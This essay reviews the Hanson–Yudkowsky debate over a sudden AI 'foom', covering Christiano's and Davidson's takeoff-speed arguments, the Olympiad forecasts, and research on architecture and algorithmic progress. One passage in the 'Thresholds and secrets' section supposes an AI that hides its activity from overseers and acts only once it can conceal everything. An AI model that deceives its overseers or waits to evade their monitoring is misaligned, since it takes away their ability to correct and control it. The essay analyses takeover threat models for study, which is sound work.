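Hanson explained the citation evidence in 2018. When each paper's citation count is divided by the average for its field and year, the results in most fields fall on the same curve. The curve is close to lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve. Hanson reasoned that if machine learning were unusually lumpy, its most important papers would stand further above the average than those of other fields. He expected that they would not, but he gave no figures for machine learning.

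The test was partly an answer to Yudkowsky, who had asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Yudkowsky's example of a lump was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used nothing that people had learned about the game over centuries, yet it played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large advance, like one large earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of how often such events occur, but that two in a row would be stronger evidence.

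That is a fair reply about a single program, but the citation test has weaknesses too. A lognormal curve has a long tail, so a field whose citations follow it can still depend heavily on a few papers. Hanson recognised that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, though he thought this unlikely. If they did, the best paper would get about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the second best or a hundred times better, and every field would produce the same curve. Citation counts also leave out work that companies and armies keep secret.

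A more serious difficulty is that small advances can add up to a sudden result. One reader of Hanson's post gave the example of the atomic bomb. Many improvements each produced no explosion on their own, but together they took the yield from nothing to 22 kilotons of TNT. Fermi's reactor behaved similarly as k, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, passed 1. Even if every discovery in AI is small, an AI could therefore cross a threshold after which its progress speeds up. Hanson's evidence makes it unlikely that one team will make most of the discoveries, but it is weaker evidence about what happens to the team that makes the last one.

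Hanson lists nuclear weapons and the origin of humans among the exceptions, where much of the value came from a big innovation. The origin of humans is an awkward exception for his argument because it is the closest precedent for a new kind of mind.

### Which past cases are relevant?

Much of the exchange in November 2008 was about whether history could settle the matter. Yudkowsky divided predictions into three kinds. If we understand every part of a system precisely, as with a moon rocket, we can calculate a result that nobody has seen before. He called this the strong inside view. If a problem resembles many earlier ones, and people tend to be too optimistic about it, we do better to take the outside view and assume it will go as the earlier ones did. He thought neither would work for something new, where the underlying causes have changed. The best we can do then is reason about the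 causes and draw only loose conclusions, which he called the weak inside view.

His example was Moore's law. He thought it was reasonable to extend the trend from 2008 to 2015, because the same kind of engineers would be doing the work, but not past the arrival of minds that think a million times faster, because the speed of human thought was one of the trend's causes. He could not say how much faster progress would become, but he would be "downright indignant" if it became slower.

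Hanson rejected the choice between surface resemblance and deep causes. He argued that all reasoning leaves out some details, and that the question determines which ones we can ignore. To work out how hard a hammer strikes, we need its length and the mass of its head. To decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, we need its length and conductivity, and to decide whether it would look good on a wall, we need its texture and colour. None of these descriptions is deeper than the others. He thought growth economics had the most useful concepts for studying a system whose ability grows mainly because its knowledge grows, and thousands of researchers had tested those concepts over decades.

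Yudkowsky asked how Hanson had decided which events belonged together. He said that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came close to assuming the conclusion. He compared two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. We can observe that other people who drank it died, or we can work out what the poison does to the junctions between nerves and muscles. The second method works even if nobody has drunk hemlock before. Yudkowsky thought the only event comparable to recursive self-improvement was the appearance of the first molecule that copied itself, which nobody could have predicted from the billions of years before it.

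The origins of farming and industry offer a test of both approaches. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that writing and science had caused these changes because they improved how people think. He objected that few early farmers could write and that what people wrote did little for farming. He found it more plausible that farming began once people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking, he argued, had also appeared in many times and places without much effect. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

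Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had read too much into his remarks, and admitted that he had not thought of farming as a major innovation. He then included it in his scheme as a step towards cities, specialists and writing, much as in his later account of cascades. This explanation is plausible, but he offered it after Hanson had raised the problem. Hanson's concepts account better for farming and industry, partly because he measures progress by population and resource use, which those two events changed enormously.

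Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong things to measure. If a new breed of wolf were 20 per cent better at hunting but needed 10 per cent more energy, it would replace the old breed. But if the supply of rabbits were fixed, the land would support about 9 per cent fewer wolves, even though their design had improved. Better weapons could also be an advance in design and still leave fewer people alive. He would have preferred to measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, which is very hard to do from fossils.

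Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could not connect his concepts to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky could connect them to some other data. Yudkowsky said that this depended on how precise the prediction had to be. He argued that forecasting the next doubling time requires a close fit to past data, but answering an obvious question, such as whether to expect rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period, does not. He thought it was similarly easy to answer whether returns fall within the narrow range that allows a smooth, soft takeoff. That is hard to accept, because this was one of his main disagreements with Hanson, and the answer depends on the size of returns that nobody has measured.

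AI Impacts records Hanson as expecting human-level AI to take at least a century, perhaps several, and as seeing nothing to distinguish the current boom from earlier ones. The boom has since gone much further than those did, which counts against his use of past booms to predict timing. He could still be right that no single project will own human-level AI, even if he is wrong about when it arrives.

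Both approaches need a theory. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* remarks that the result depends on which trends we treat as fundamental and which we derive from them, and that this choice is already a model. Yudkowsky's criticism is strongest against Hanson's figure for the next doubling time, which assumes that a new cause will act on roughly the scale of the old ones. Hanson's strongest objection is to the claim that takeoff would take days or weeks, because this is a quantitative prediction from a theory that Yudkowsky said could support only qualitative ones.

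### Hanson since the debate

In June 2011, the month of the Jane Street debate, Hanson made his point in a parody called "The Betterness Explosion", a title echoed years later in his podcast with Hanania, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*. He imagined someone discovering a general theory of betterness and using it to improve everything, including the theory itself. Few people would worry about this, because what makes a better cup of tea has little to do with what makes a better car. Hanson thought "intelligence" might be a similar word, a name for being good at many different tasks, with no single thing behind it to improve. One critic replied that much of intelligence consists of learning general patterns from examples, and that a powerful theory of this already exists, though it doesn't explain how to build a practical machine.

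Hanson's fullest later version of the argument came in 2014, after he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wrote that a mind that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and that one much better at innovation needs better versions of most of them. He could not see how a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce so many. He had admired Cyc, a long-running attempt to give a computer everyday knowledge, for similar reasons. He compared the hope of a single superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and pictures a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

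He also asked why the feedback loop of software improving software should help one project so much more than everyone else. Suppose a project starts with a ten-thousandth of the world's capacity to innovate. To catch up with the rest of the world in four weeks, it must double its capacity a little over thirteen times, or about once every two days, while everyone else hardly grows. It would not catch up if everyone's growth sped up equally, so it needs an advantage that others cannot buy or copy in time. Hanson complained that Bostrom had assumed such an advantage without arguing for it.

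By 2017, Hanson was arguing that the probability of foom should decide how much society spends on AI risk now. Companies already have good reasons to keep control of their own systems, and law, competition and social norms restrain those that don't. If one small system could quickly become stronger than everyone else combined, these restraints might not work, and its initial design would matter much more. Hanson thought that if foom is very unlikely, most of the work could wait until people understand the systems they need to control. However, many AIs that improve together could also become hard to control, so the case for waiting depends on more than speed and locality. Hanson recognised that concern, but he thought later generations had always taken over from earlier ones, and he was not sure people should try to prevent it.

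In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson discussed Drexler's proposal that advanced AI will consist of many specialised services. Drexler wrote about the lumpiness of tasks, or how much one system has to do by itself. A service that translates documents can be separate from the service that trains translators, and neither has a job broad enough to make it seek control of the world. Critics replied that many complex tasks do not divide neatly, and that systems trained as a whole had outperformed systems assembled from separate parts in vision and language.

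Hanson compared these critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end in a few gigantic firms. Economists have since found that a firm should make something itself, rather than buy it, if the work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract, and that otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson expected AI to follow a similar pattern, and thought large systems would need a lot of internal structure. The evidence since 2019 has mostly favoured the critics on whether one system can do many tasks, because a single language model now does translation, programming and question answering, which once needed separate systems. But a model that does many tasks can still have close competitors, so this does not refute Hanson's claim about innovation.

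In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson found the new models' range of abilities impressive, but noted that they had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". Their makers had used fairly simple designs, enormous numbers of parameters and very large datasets. The best models were not much better than the second and third best, which he took as weak evidence against a future in which one system is vastly ahead. He concluded that foom was still possible, but that recent events had not made it more likely.

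Hanson did concede in 2022 that architecture had substantially influenced the new systems' performance, though not obviously more than in most earlier AI. In 2014, he had said that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. His remark about self-improvement has held up less well, because AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones, and the models of 2022 could not show what would happen once they did.

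The subject has since become a smaller part of Hanson's public writing. His posts on *Overcoming Bias* between 18 September and 26 October 2026 are mostly about morality and cultural drift, his term for changes in a society's values that no feedback corrects. One, "Don't Other AIs", is about people's attitudes to AI, and none has "foom" in its title.

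## A third view: fast but gradual change

Hanson expected brain emulations to speed up the whole economy. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a guest post from November 2008, Carl Shulman described how they could instead produce a hard takeoff inside a single project.

Shulman's scenario begins when running an emulated engineer costs less than paying a human one. A project might need several thousand staff to get that far, but from then on it can copy its engineers instead of hiring more people. If a government gave the project a large share of the country's server farms, many millions of copies could start work at once on reducing the computing power each emulation needs. Each success would let the same machines run more researchers.

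Shulman put this loop into an equation. The project's knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years it has spent on improving emulations. If h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, then ds/dt = h·e, and e depends on s. He concluded that the loop might become very slow with too little hardware, and that ten times as much would cause an immediate explosion. The equation does not quite support this. Ten times as much hardware makes everything happen ten times faster, so a doubling that would have taken ten months takes one, but growth that was slowing down before still slows down. The extra hardware still matters, because a project that goes from thousands of researchers to millions might do a year's work in a day, provided that so many researchers can work together usefully.

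Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion". He said that a company that makes good emulations becomes rich, but anyone else with money can invest in research too. Yudkowsky replied that the company would get its researchers wholesale while others paid retail. Hanson answered that the company's researchers are not really cheaper, because whenever it uses an emulation itself, it gives up the rent someone else would have paid. This is correct for a company that rents out its emulations, but Shulman was describing a project that keeps its design secret because selling it would mean losing control of it. His scenario therefore requires either that the project can hide its main advance while it collects an enormous amount of hardware, or that a government takes it over.

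### Christiano's definition

By the late 2010s, machine learning had advanced much faster than brain emulation, and Hanson's forecast seemed less relevant. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a new case for gradual change in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in the debate.

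Christiano defines a slow takeoff by the growth of world output. He predicts that output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. World output now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than the world economy has ever grown.

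In a slow takeoff, AI would also have large effects before anyone had built a superintelligence, and Christiano concluded that slower takeoff means a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky thought this was misleading. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to arrive later, so the large effects may come earlier relative to superintelligence but at a later date.

Christiano's definition of a fast takeoff also covers much more than foom. If growth went from 5 per cent a year to 100 per cent within two years, the takeoff would count as fast even if hundreds of companies shared in it. According to Alexander, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff in this broad sense, not of one AI taking over the world in a week.

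### Why a weaker version should come first

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one will have almost as large an effect. Companies have a strong reason to build the weaker AI. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train one that would only transform the world, and earned huge profits in the meantime.

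When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. He expected AI's contribution to AI research to grow steadily until it passed the human contribution, and he saw no reason why AI should already be improving extremely fast at that point. If AI contributes 1 per cent as much as human researchers do and its contribution quadruples every year, it reaches 4 per cent after one year, 16 after two and 64 after three, and passes the human contribution a few months later. Everyone in the field would have noticed well beforehand. To go from 1 per cent to 100 per cent in a day, AI would have to double its contribution every few hours while it was still doing almost none of the work.

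Christiano therefore estimated the length of a takeoff from how long AI would take to double in usefulness around this crossover. He thought this doubling would take about a year rather than weeks. Progress could then accelerate sharply, because once AI had made the whole field twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. These intervals halve each time, as they do in Yudkowsky's 1996 timetable, and if the first doubling takes a year, they add up to two years.

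Christiano accepted Yudkowsky's point that feedback might become very strong, but agreed with Hanson that weaker systems would precede the AI at the end of the process. If one system could foom in a day, he argued, a system from years earlier could have done so in a month, and would therefore have foomed first. He also expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI research by then, which would make it hard for a newcomer to find a large improvement that everyone else had missed.

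Alexander explains that the speed of takeoff affects how people can prepare. In a gradual takeoff, people can test AIs that are slightly below human level and persuade governments to act, but many companies and states will shape the outcome and nobody will control it. In a sudden takeoff, the first project has far more control, but it has to solve the safety problems in advance, without trial and error.

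### Thresholds and secrets

Yudkowsky rejected world output as a measure. He expected it to keep growing at its usual rate until an AI killed everyone, because regulation would keep earlier systems from changing the economy much. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and most of the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. This is a good objection to the definition, because output depends on how quickly people adopt a technology as well as on what it can do. AI's abilities could improve smoothly without output ever doubling in four years.

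He also denied that similar designs must have similar effects. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80 per cent slower than the one that worked. An AI's own incentives could create another threshold. If it could hide only 95 per cent of its activity, it would do nothing suspicious to avoid getting caught, but it might act as soon as it could hide everything.

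On self-improvement, Yudkowsky returned to Fermi's reactor and its threshold at a k of 1. But the reactor also illustrates Christiano's point. When k is below 1 and an outside source keeps adding neutrons, the reaction settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − k). In AI research, people are the outside source. If each improvement leads to half of another one on average, k is 0.5 and the total is twice what people produce by themselves. With a k of 0.9 it is ten times as much, and with 0.99 it is a hundred times. People would have plenty of warning if k took years to rise from 0.5 to 1, but very little if it took a week. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how quickly AI will approach the threshold.

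Yudkowsky thought the approach could be quick because the key idea might be what the investor Peter Thiel calls a secret, something people could find out but few have. Someone might then spend a billion dollars on the right method before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Yudkowsky said that a team of about 15 people built AlphaGo using Google's hardware, while other companies were spending billions on other kinds of software. Christiano replied that leaps like this happen when a large laboratory enters a field where only individual programmers had worked, and that leading AI projects have already made the easy improvements.

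The most capable systems built since then have come from the companies that spend the most on them. This favours Christiano so far, but it does not rule out a late surprise. Yudkowsky also allowed that superintelligence might come from an approach many companies were already pursuing, though he expected the result to be just as deadly.

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is harder for Christiano. The two species have brains built in much the same way, but only humans have gone to the Moon. He replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release undeveloped abilities. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when it sets one up, but few companies would make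 that mistake.

Yudkowsky answered that the jump is still evidence about how minds can work. He argued that because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, some fairly small change must make a chimpanzee-like brain good at a vast range of new tasks. That inference is reasonable, but AI developers could still find such a change all at once or after years of selling partial versions. Alexander concluded that the comparison deserved little weight.

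### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view implied extraordinary events at the end and nothing unusual before then. For example, Christiano expected income from Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, to start below $10 million a year and roughly double annually. But Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

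In November 2021, they did find one question on which their odds differed: whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Olympiad is an annual contest in which the best secondary-school students write full proofs. Christiano (2022) records in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave 8 per cent for gold and 4 per cent for solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent for gold.

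In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei on the conditions: two exams of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language. According to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

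Yudkowsky made the better forecast, but both men had thought the event unlikely. He had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so a strict tally would double Yudkowsky's weight as a forecaster relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by about a tenth. Christiano agreed, however, that it would be reasonable to update little on a question that neither of them had studied carefully.

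Christiano had also said in advance that a win for Yudkowsky would raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. That is a large change for evidence that, by his own account, has little to do with whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so there was no trend to break. An AI had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, so the result was not entirely sudden. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* calls medals "a fickle metric". The score needed for gold depends on how well the human contestants do, and a year's problems may happen to suit machines. Yudkowsky's success shows that AI learned one difficult skill sooner than Christiano expected, but it is weak evidence about how long a takeoff would last.

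### How long a gradual takeoff might take

Tom Davidson tried to estimate this directly in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. He measured what AI could do rather than how widely people had adopted it, which avoids much of Yudkowsky's objection to using world output as a measure.

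Davidson's method relies on "effective compute", which combines computing power with the quality of algorithms. Halving the computing power an algorithm needs for the same result doubles effective compute. He first estimated the gap between the effective compute needed to train AI that does a fifth of the tasks and AI that does all of them. He then estimated how quickly effective compute would grow as companies spent more and AI took over more of the research. For example, if the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing it takes four years, or less if AI speeds up the growth. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson credits Shulman with introducing many of the core ideas.

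In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson (2023) gave the following odds, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. The second column covers the whole economy, and the third covers only AI research and development tasks.

| Time from 20% to 100% | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | about 10% | no figure |
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
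| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff is about three years when measured across the whole economy. Takeoff is longer when measured by AI research alone, because he expected AI to automate that field first. By the time AI could do a fifth of all work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research and speeding up later progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander adds that Davidson expected AI to become significantly superhuman within a year of being able to do every job. Alexander compares the process to skiing down Mount Everest, which is continuous but still terrifying.

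These odds are judgements. Nobody has measured the gap in effective compute between the two kinds of AI, and Davidson called his figure for a takeoff of under three months "especially non-robust".

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start later, when AI can do all AI research, and consider gains from software alone. Four quantities determine the result in their model:

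- how much faster software progress becomes when companies first put such AI to work;
- the returns to research, r, or how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort;
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits;
- how much less each extra researcher adds when many work at the same time.

Since all four are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from a range for each. In a summary for Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, Davidson gives about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would take less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. The median is therefore between three and ten years. A "year of progress" means a year at recent rates, including the contribution from better hardware, so software has to improve unusually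 fast to match it.

To illustrate the largest gains, Davidson and Houlden cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold improvement in software might do. A company might start with 30,000 AIs, each as able as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast, and end with 30 million that think 120 times as fast as people. The gap in ability between each of these AIs and a top expert would be about three times the gap between a top expert and a typical one.

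Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. The limit to software improvement is especially uncertain. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Davidson said he had estimated this limit by asking various people how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. He agreed that a much wider range would be fair and would make the most dramatic explosions more likely.

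## Does ability come from design or from accumulated knowledge?

In Davidson's models, better software is a single quantity that grows with research. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what better software consists of. A mind has an architecture, which is its general design, and content, which is the knowledge, skills and data it has accumulated. If a few insights into architecture account for most of a mind's ability, one team could find them and get far ahead of everyone else. If content accounts for most of it, people have to gather that content piece by piece, and a small team is unlikely to gather more than the rest of the world combined. In a post that he and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson writes that if architecture is overrated, fooms that depend on it are less plausible.

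Both men thought that design and accumulated knowledge mattered. Hanson accepted that architecture can affect how fast an AI grows. But he understood Yudkowsky to be describing an AI that might double its ability in an hour, and he doubted that people would soon find an architecture that made so much difference. Yudkowsky accepted that knowledge builds on knowledge, but he expected changes to a mind's design to have larger effects, because everything the mind learns or makes depends on that design.

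### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's best evidence for the power of design was the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which he later raised against Christiano as well. By his figures, the human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. The human brain does not seem to need a hundred times as much computing power as a chimpanzee's, or a thousand times as many genes. Yet only humans build computers and spacecraft. Yudkowsky thought people overlook the brain's design because they cannot see it at work when they examine their own thoughts. He suggested that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve little.

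He wrote the point as a dialogue between two observers who have never seen intelligence and are watching the first humans. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genes with humans, so they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. Even if chimpanzees were worse at everything, the economic law of comparative advantage implies that humans would still gain by trading with them. The believer expects humans to leave chimpanzees behind but cannot say exactly why. He suggests that slightly better machinery for abstract thought might speed up all later learning, or that a single missing part might make the difference between walking and flying.

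The sceptic's arguments in Yudkowsky's dialogue sound sensible but lead to the wrong answer, which is a fair reason to be wary of relying on them for AI. However, Yudkowsky already knew that the jump he was writing about had happened. In a similar dialogue where the believer expected beavers to take over the world, the sceptic would have been right.

Hanson did not deny that early humans had better brains. He replied that they kept their advantage because useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so the improvement could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, new ideas have also spread by imitation and speech, which has limited how far the first people to have an idea could get ahead of their neighbours.

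History since then shows how much accumulated knowledge can do. By Yudkowsky's own account, human brains have stayed roughly the same for the last ten thousand years, while people went from the first farms to nuclear reactors. The difference came from the growing body of knowledge that each generation inherited. A child from ten thousand years ago would presumably learn to read and write programs if raised by a modern family, though a chimpanzee raised the same way would not.

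The design of the human brain has hardly changed across history, yet accumulated knowledge has made people far more capable. A child and a chimpanzee raised in the same house have access to much the same knowledge, but the child becomes far more capable because its brain is designed differently. If ability is roughly the product of design and knowledge, the question of which contributed more has no answer, just as a field's area can't be credited more to its length or its width.

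For a takeoff, the source of ability matters less than how quickly one project can improve an AI's design and add to its knowledge. Evolution took millions of years to produce the human brain, and people then took thousands of years to accumulate what they know. An AI project can alter a design in an afternoon. It also does not have to rediscover what people already know if it can get that knowledge into the machine. In 2008, nobody knew how to do that on a large scale.

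### EURISKO and Cyc

Douglas Lenat had worked on both design and accumulated knowledge. Most of the conceptual effort on EURISKO, his program of self-modifying rules, went into finding a way to write the rules so that they could usefully change themselves without breaking. The program did well at designing circuits and at a war game before it stalled, which Yudkowsky attributed to its lack of insight.

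Lenat instead concluded that researchers overrate architecture, and that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge. In his next project, Cyc, he therefore planned to have staff enter everyday common sense by hand until the system had enough knowledge to ask questions, read and learn for itself. In a 1993 passage that Hanson quotes, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that sooner or later "someone has to bite the Content bullet".

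In his 2008 post "I Heart Cyc", Hanson argued that anyone who thought EURISKO the best self-improving AI ever built, as Yudkowsky did, should take seriously the conclusion of its builder, Lenat, that an AI needs to know a lot. Hanson granted that people could criticise many of the choices made in Cyc, Lenat's collection of knowledge, such as its logic-like language and its focus on answering questions instead of acting. He also thought Cyc contained too small a fraction of common sense to give much hope of human-level AI soon. But in his view no other collection of knowledge came near it in size and scope. If knowledge mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat thought, Hanson expected serious AI projects to translate Cyc's knowledge and use it.

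Yudkowsky thought almost all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random label and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as well as before. But a statement in Cyc that Paris is the capital of France would become a statement that G17 has relation G4 to G82, and Yudkowsky thought nothing in the system connected those labels to cities or countries. He made an exception for some simple mathematics, since Cyc might really be able to count to four. He also compared Cyc with a chimpanzee that has learned to hold up three signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France". The chimpanzee does not know the fact, even though its brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc.

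Hanson objected that conversation is a kind of action, and that people would also lose the ability to converse if random labels replaced every word they heard or spoke. He added that computers could already do many things that nobody could train a chimpanzee to do. He thought we don't know whether answering encyclopedia questions is the best weak ability to start from.

EURISKO's failure doesn't show which of these readings is right. The program had little knowledge and, by Yudkowsky's standards, a poor design, and nobody built a version that improved only one of the two. Cyc is closer to a test, because it added knowledge on a large scale. It never became the foundation for later AI that Hanson thought it might be, which counts against entering knowledge by hand. Whether a machine could gain as much from knowledge acquired in some other way remained open.

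Hanson also had reasons other than Cyc for believing that detail matters. In 2010 he compared minds to cities. The land in and around New York was worth an estimated $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how people there had organised themselves, yet nobody understands in depth why the city works so well. He imagined researchers discovering a deep theory of cities, using it to design a perfect one, and growing rich enough to conquer everyone else. Nobody worries about this, he wrote, because good cities depend mostly on "getting lots of details right". He thought the parts of a mind depend on one another in much the same way, so nobody could know enough to manage a vast redesign.

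### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that Yudkowsky had cited to Hanson as a large advance, seemed to need no human content. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave it only the rules of Go and started it with random play. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had begun by learning from games between human experts. After forty days, AlphaGo Zero beat a much stronger version, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11.

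Yudkowsky took this as support for his side of the debate, because a fairly simple design had overtaken centuries of accumulated human knowledge in a few days, much as he expected a good enough AI to do in general. If Go players' knowledge mattered so little to the program, perhaps the knowledge that Hanson thought an AI would have to collect from the world also mattered less than he supposed.

But AlphaGo Zero still needed a vast amount of content. In its first three days, it learned from about 4.9 million games against itself, far more than any person could play in a lifetime. The program could generate this content itself because Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate any game perfectly and determine who won. No such simulator exists for running a company or treating a disease, so a program cannot learn those things the same way.

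Go is also a single task. Hanson thought that a broadly capable mind needs thousands of good parts, and a program that plays one game supplies at most one of them. DeepMind showed that a better design and enough computing power can replace human knowledge where a machine can check its own results. Once AI companies had built systems with much wider abilities, it became more important to know how much useful work meets that condition.

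### What language models did to both positions

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. Nearly all leading models use some form of the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its central idea is that the network calculates, for each word, which other words in the passage matter most to it. Engineers can write the design in a few hundred lines of code, and they use much the same design for law, poetry and programming. Most of what a model knows about these subjects comes from text that people had already written.

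Lenat's diagnosis that programs learn slowly because they have too little knowledge looks better than it did in 2008, since a network trained on an enormous amount of text can pick up a new task from a few examples. His method looks worse, because he thought people would have to enter knowledge by hand before a machine could learn by reading, and language models learn from text from the start. Hanson's forecast that serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge also failed, because developers found it much easier to collect text.

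Yudkowsky was right that typing in facts would not produce understanding. Language models do well on a version of his renaming test. Text reaches the network as arbitrary numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and the network would learn just as much if engineers swapped the numbers consistently before training. It learns how "Paris" is related to "France" from the way people use both words, and in doing so develops some of the hidden machinery that Yudkowsky said Cyc lacked.

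Yudkowsky had not expected AI to get its algorithms from training on human knowledge. In 2008 he wrote that people had not created AI because it was hard to see how the brain's invisible algorithms work and to build something that does the same job. Developers of language models never solved that problem. They trained a network on the products of human thought, and training found algorithms that the developers still only partly understand. Hanson had summarised Yudkowsky's view as saying that success would come from hard, mathematical thinking that yields deep insights into architecture. If that summary was fair, Yudkowsky was mostly wrong about how capable AI would arrive.

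Hanson's comparison of minds to cities has not held up well. He was right that the parts of a capable mind depend on one another in complicated ways that no theory fully explains. But AI companies regularly train new networks from random starting values, and training arranges the details without anyone planning them. Hanson's 2011 joke about "betterness" has a similar weakness. He doubted that any single thing explained success at many different tasks, yet training larger networks on more text improved translation, programming and answers to legal questions together.

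In 2008 Hanson also doubted that people would soon find an architecture that made a very large difference, such as letting an AI double its own ability in an hour. The Transformer came nine years later, but no AI has used it to improve itself that fast.

Yudkowsky and Hanson both assumed that one could usually tell architecture and content apart. Yudkowsky wrote that the line between an AI's algorithms and its knowledge was blurred in theory, but that in practice they could often be separated. Separating them is much harder in a trained network. If a model learns to add long numbers from worked examples, what it learns is both knowledge taken from text and an algorithm, stored in the same network weights. Neither man foresaw a system in which so much of the design would come from content.

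### Measuring the sources of progress

Researchers can still separate the recipe, which includes the network's design and the training method, from the training text, since people choose both before training starts. They usually measure an improvement by how much computing power it saves, so a method that needs a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold gain. By this measure, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The figure comes from a statistical analysis of hundreds of models, so it does not show which changes were responsible.

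Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this question by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern Transformer and changed one component at a time, such as how it represents word order or the method that adjusts its numbers during training. Most of the changes reduced the computation needed by less than half. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including that from the Transformer itself, gave a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Even after adding other researchers' generous estimates for better data and some changes they had not tested, they could explain a factor of about 76, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

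Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor by training models of different sizes. Before 2017, the standard network for language was the LSTM, which reads a text in order and carries a running memory forward. The Transformer's advantage over it grew with the amount of computation. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended these trends to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, the switch to Transformers was worth a factor of about 352.

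A second change also brought larger gains at large scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models. Two years later, a DeepMind team found that the amount of training text should grow in step with model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction contributed a factor of 3.7 by 2023. All the smaller changes together contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. By that measure, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the total gain, and the two large changes together account for 88 per cent.

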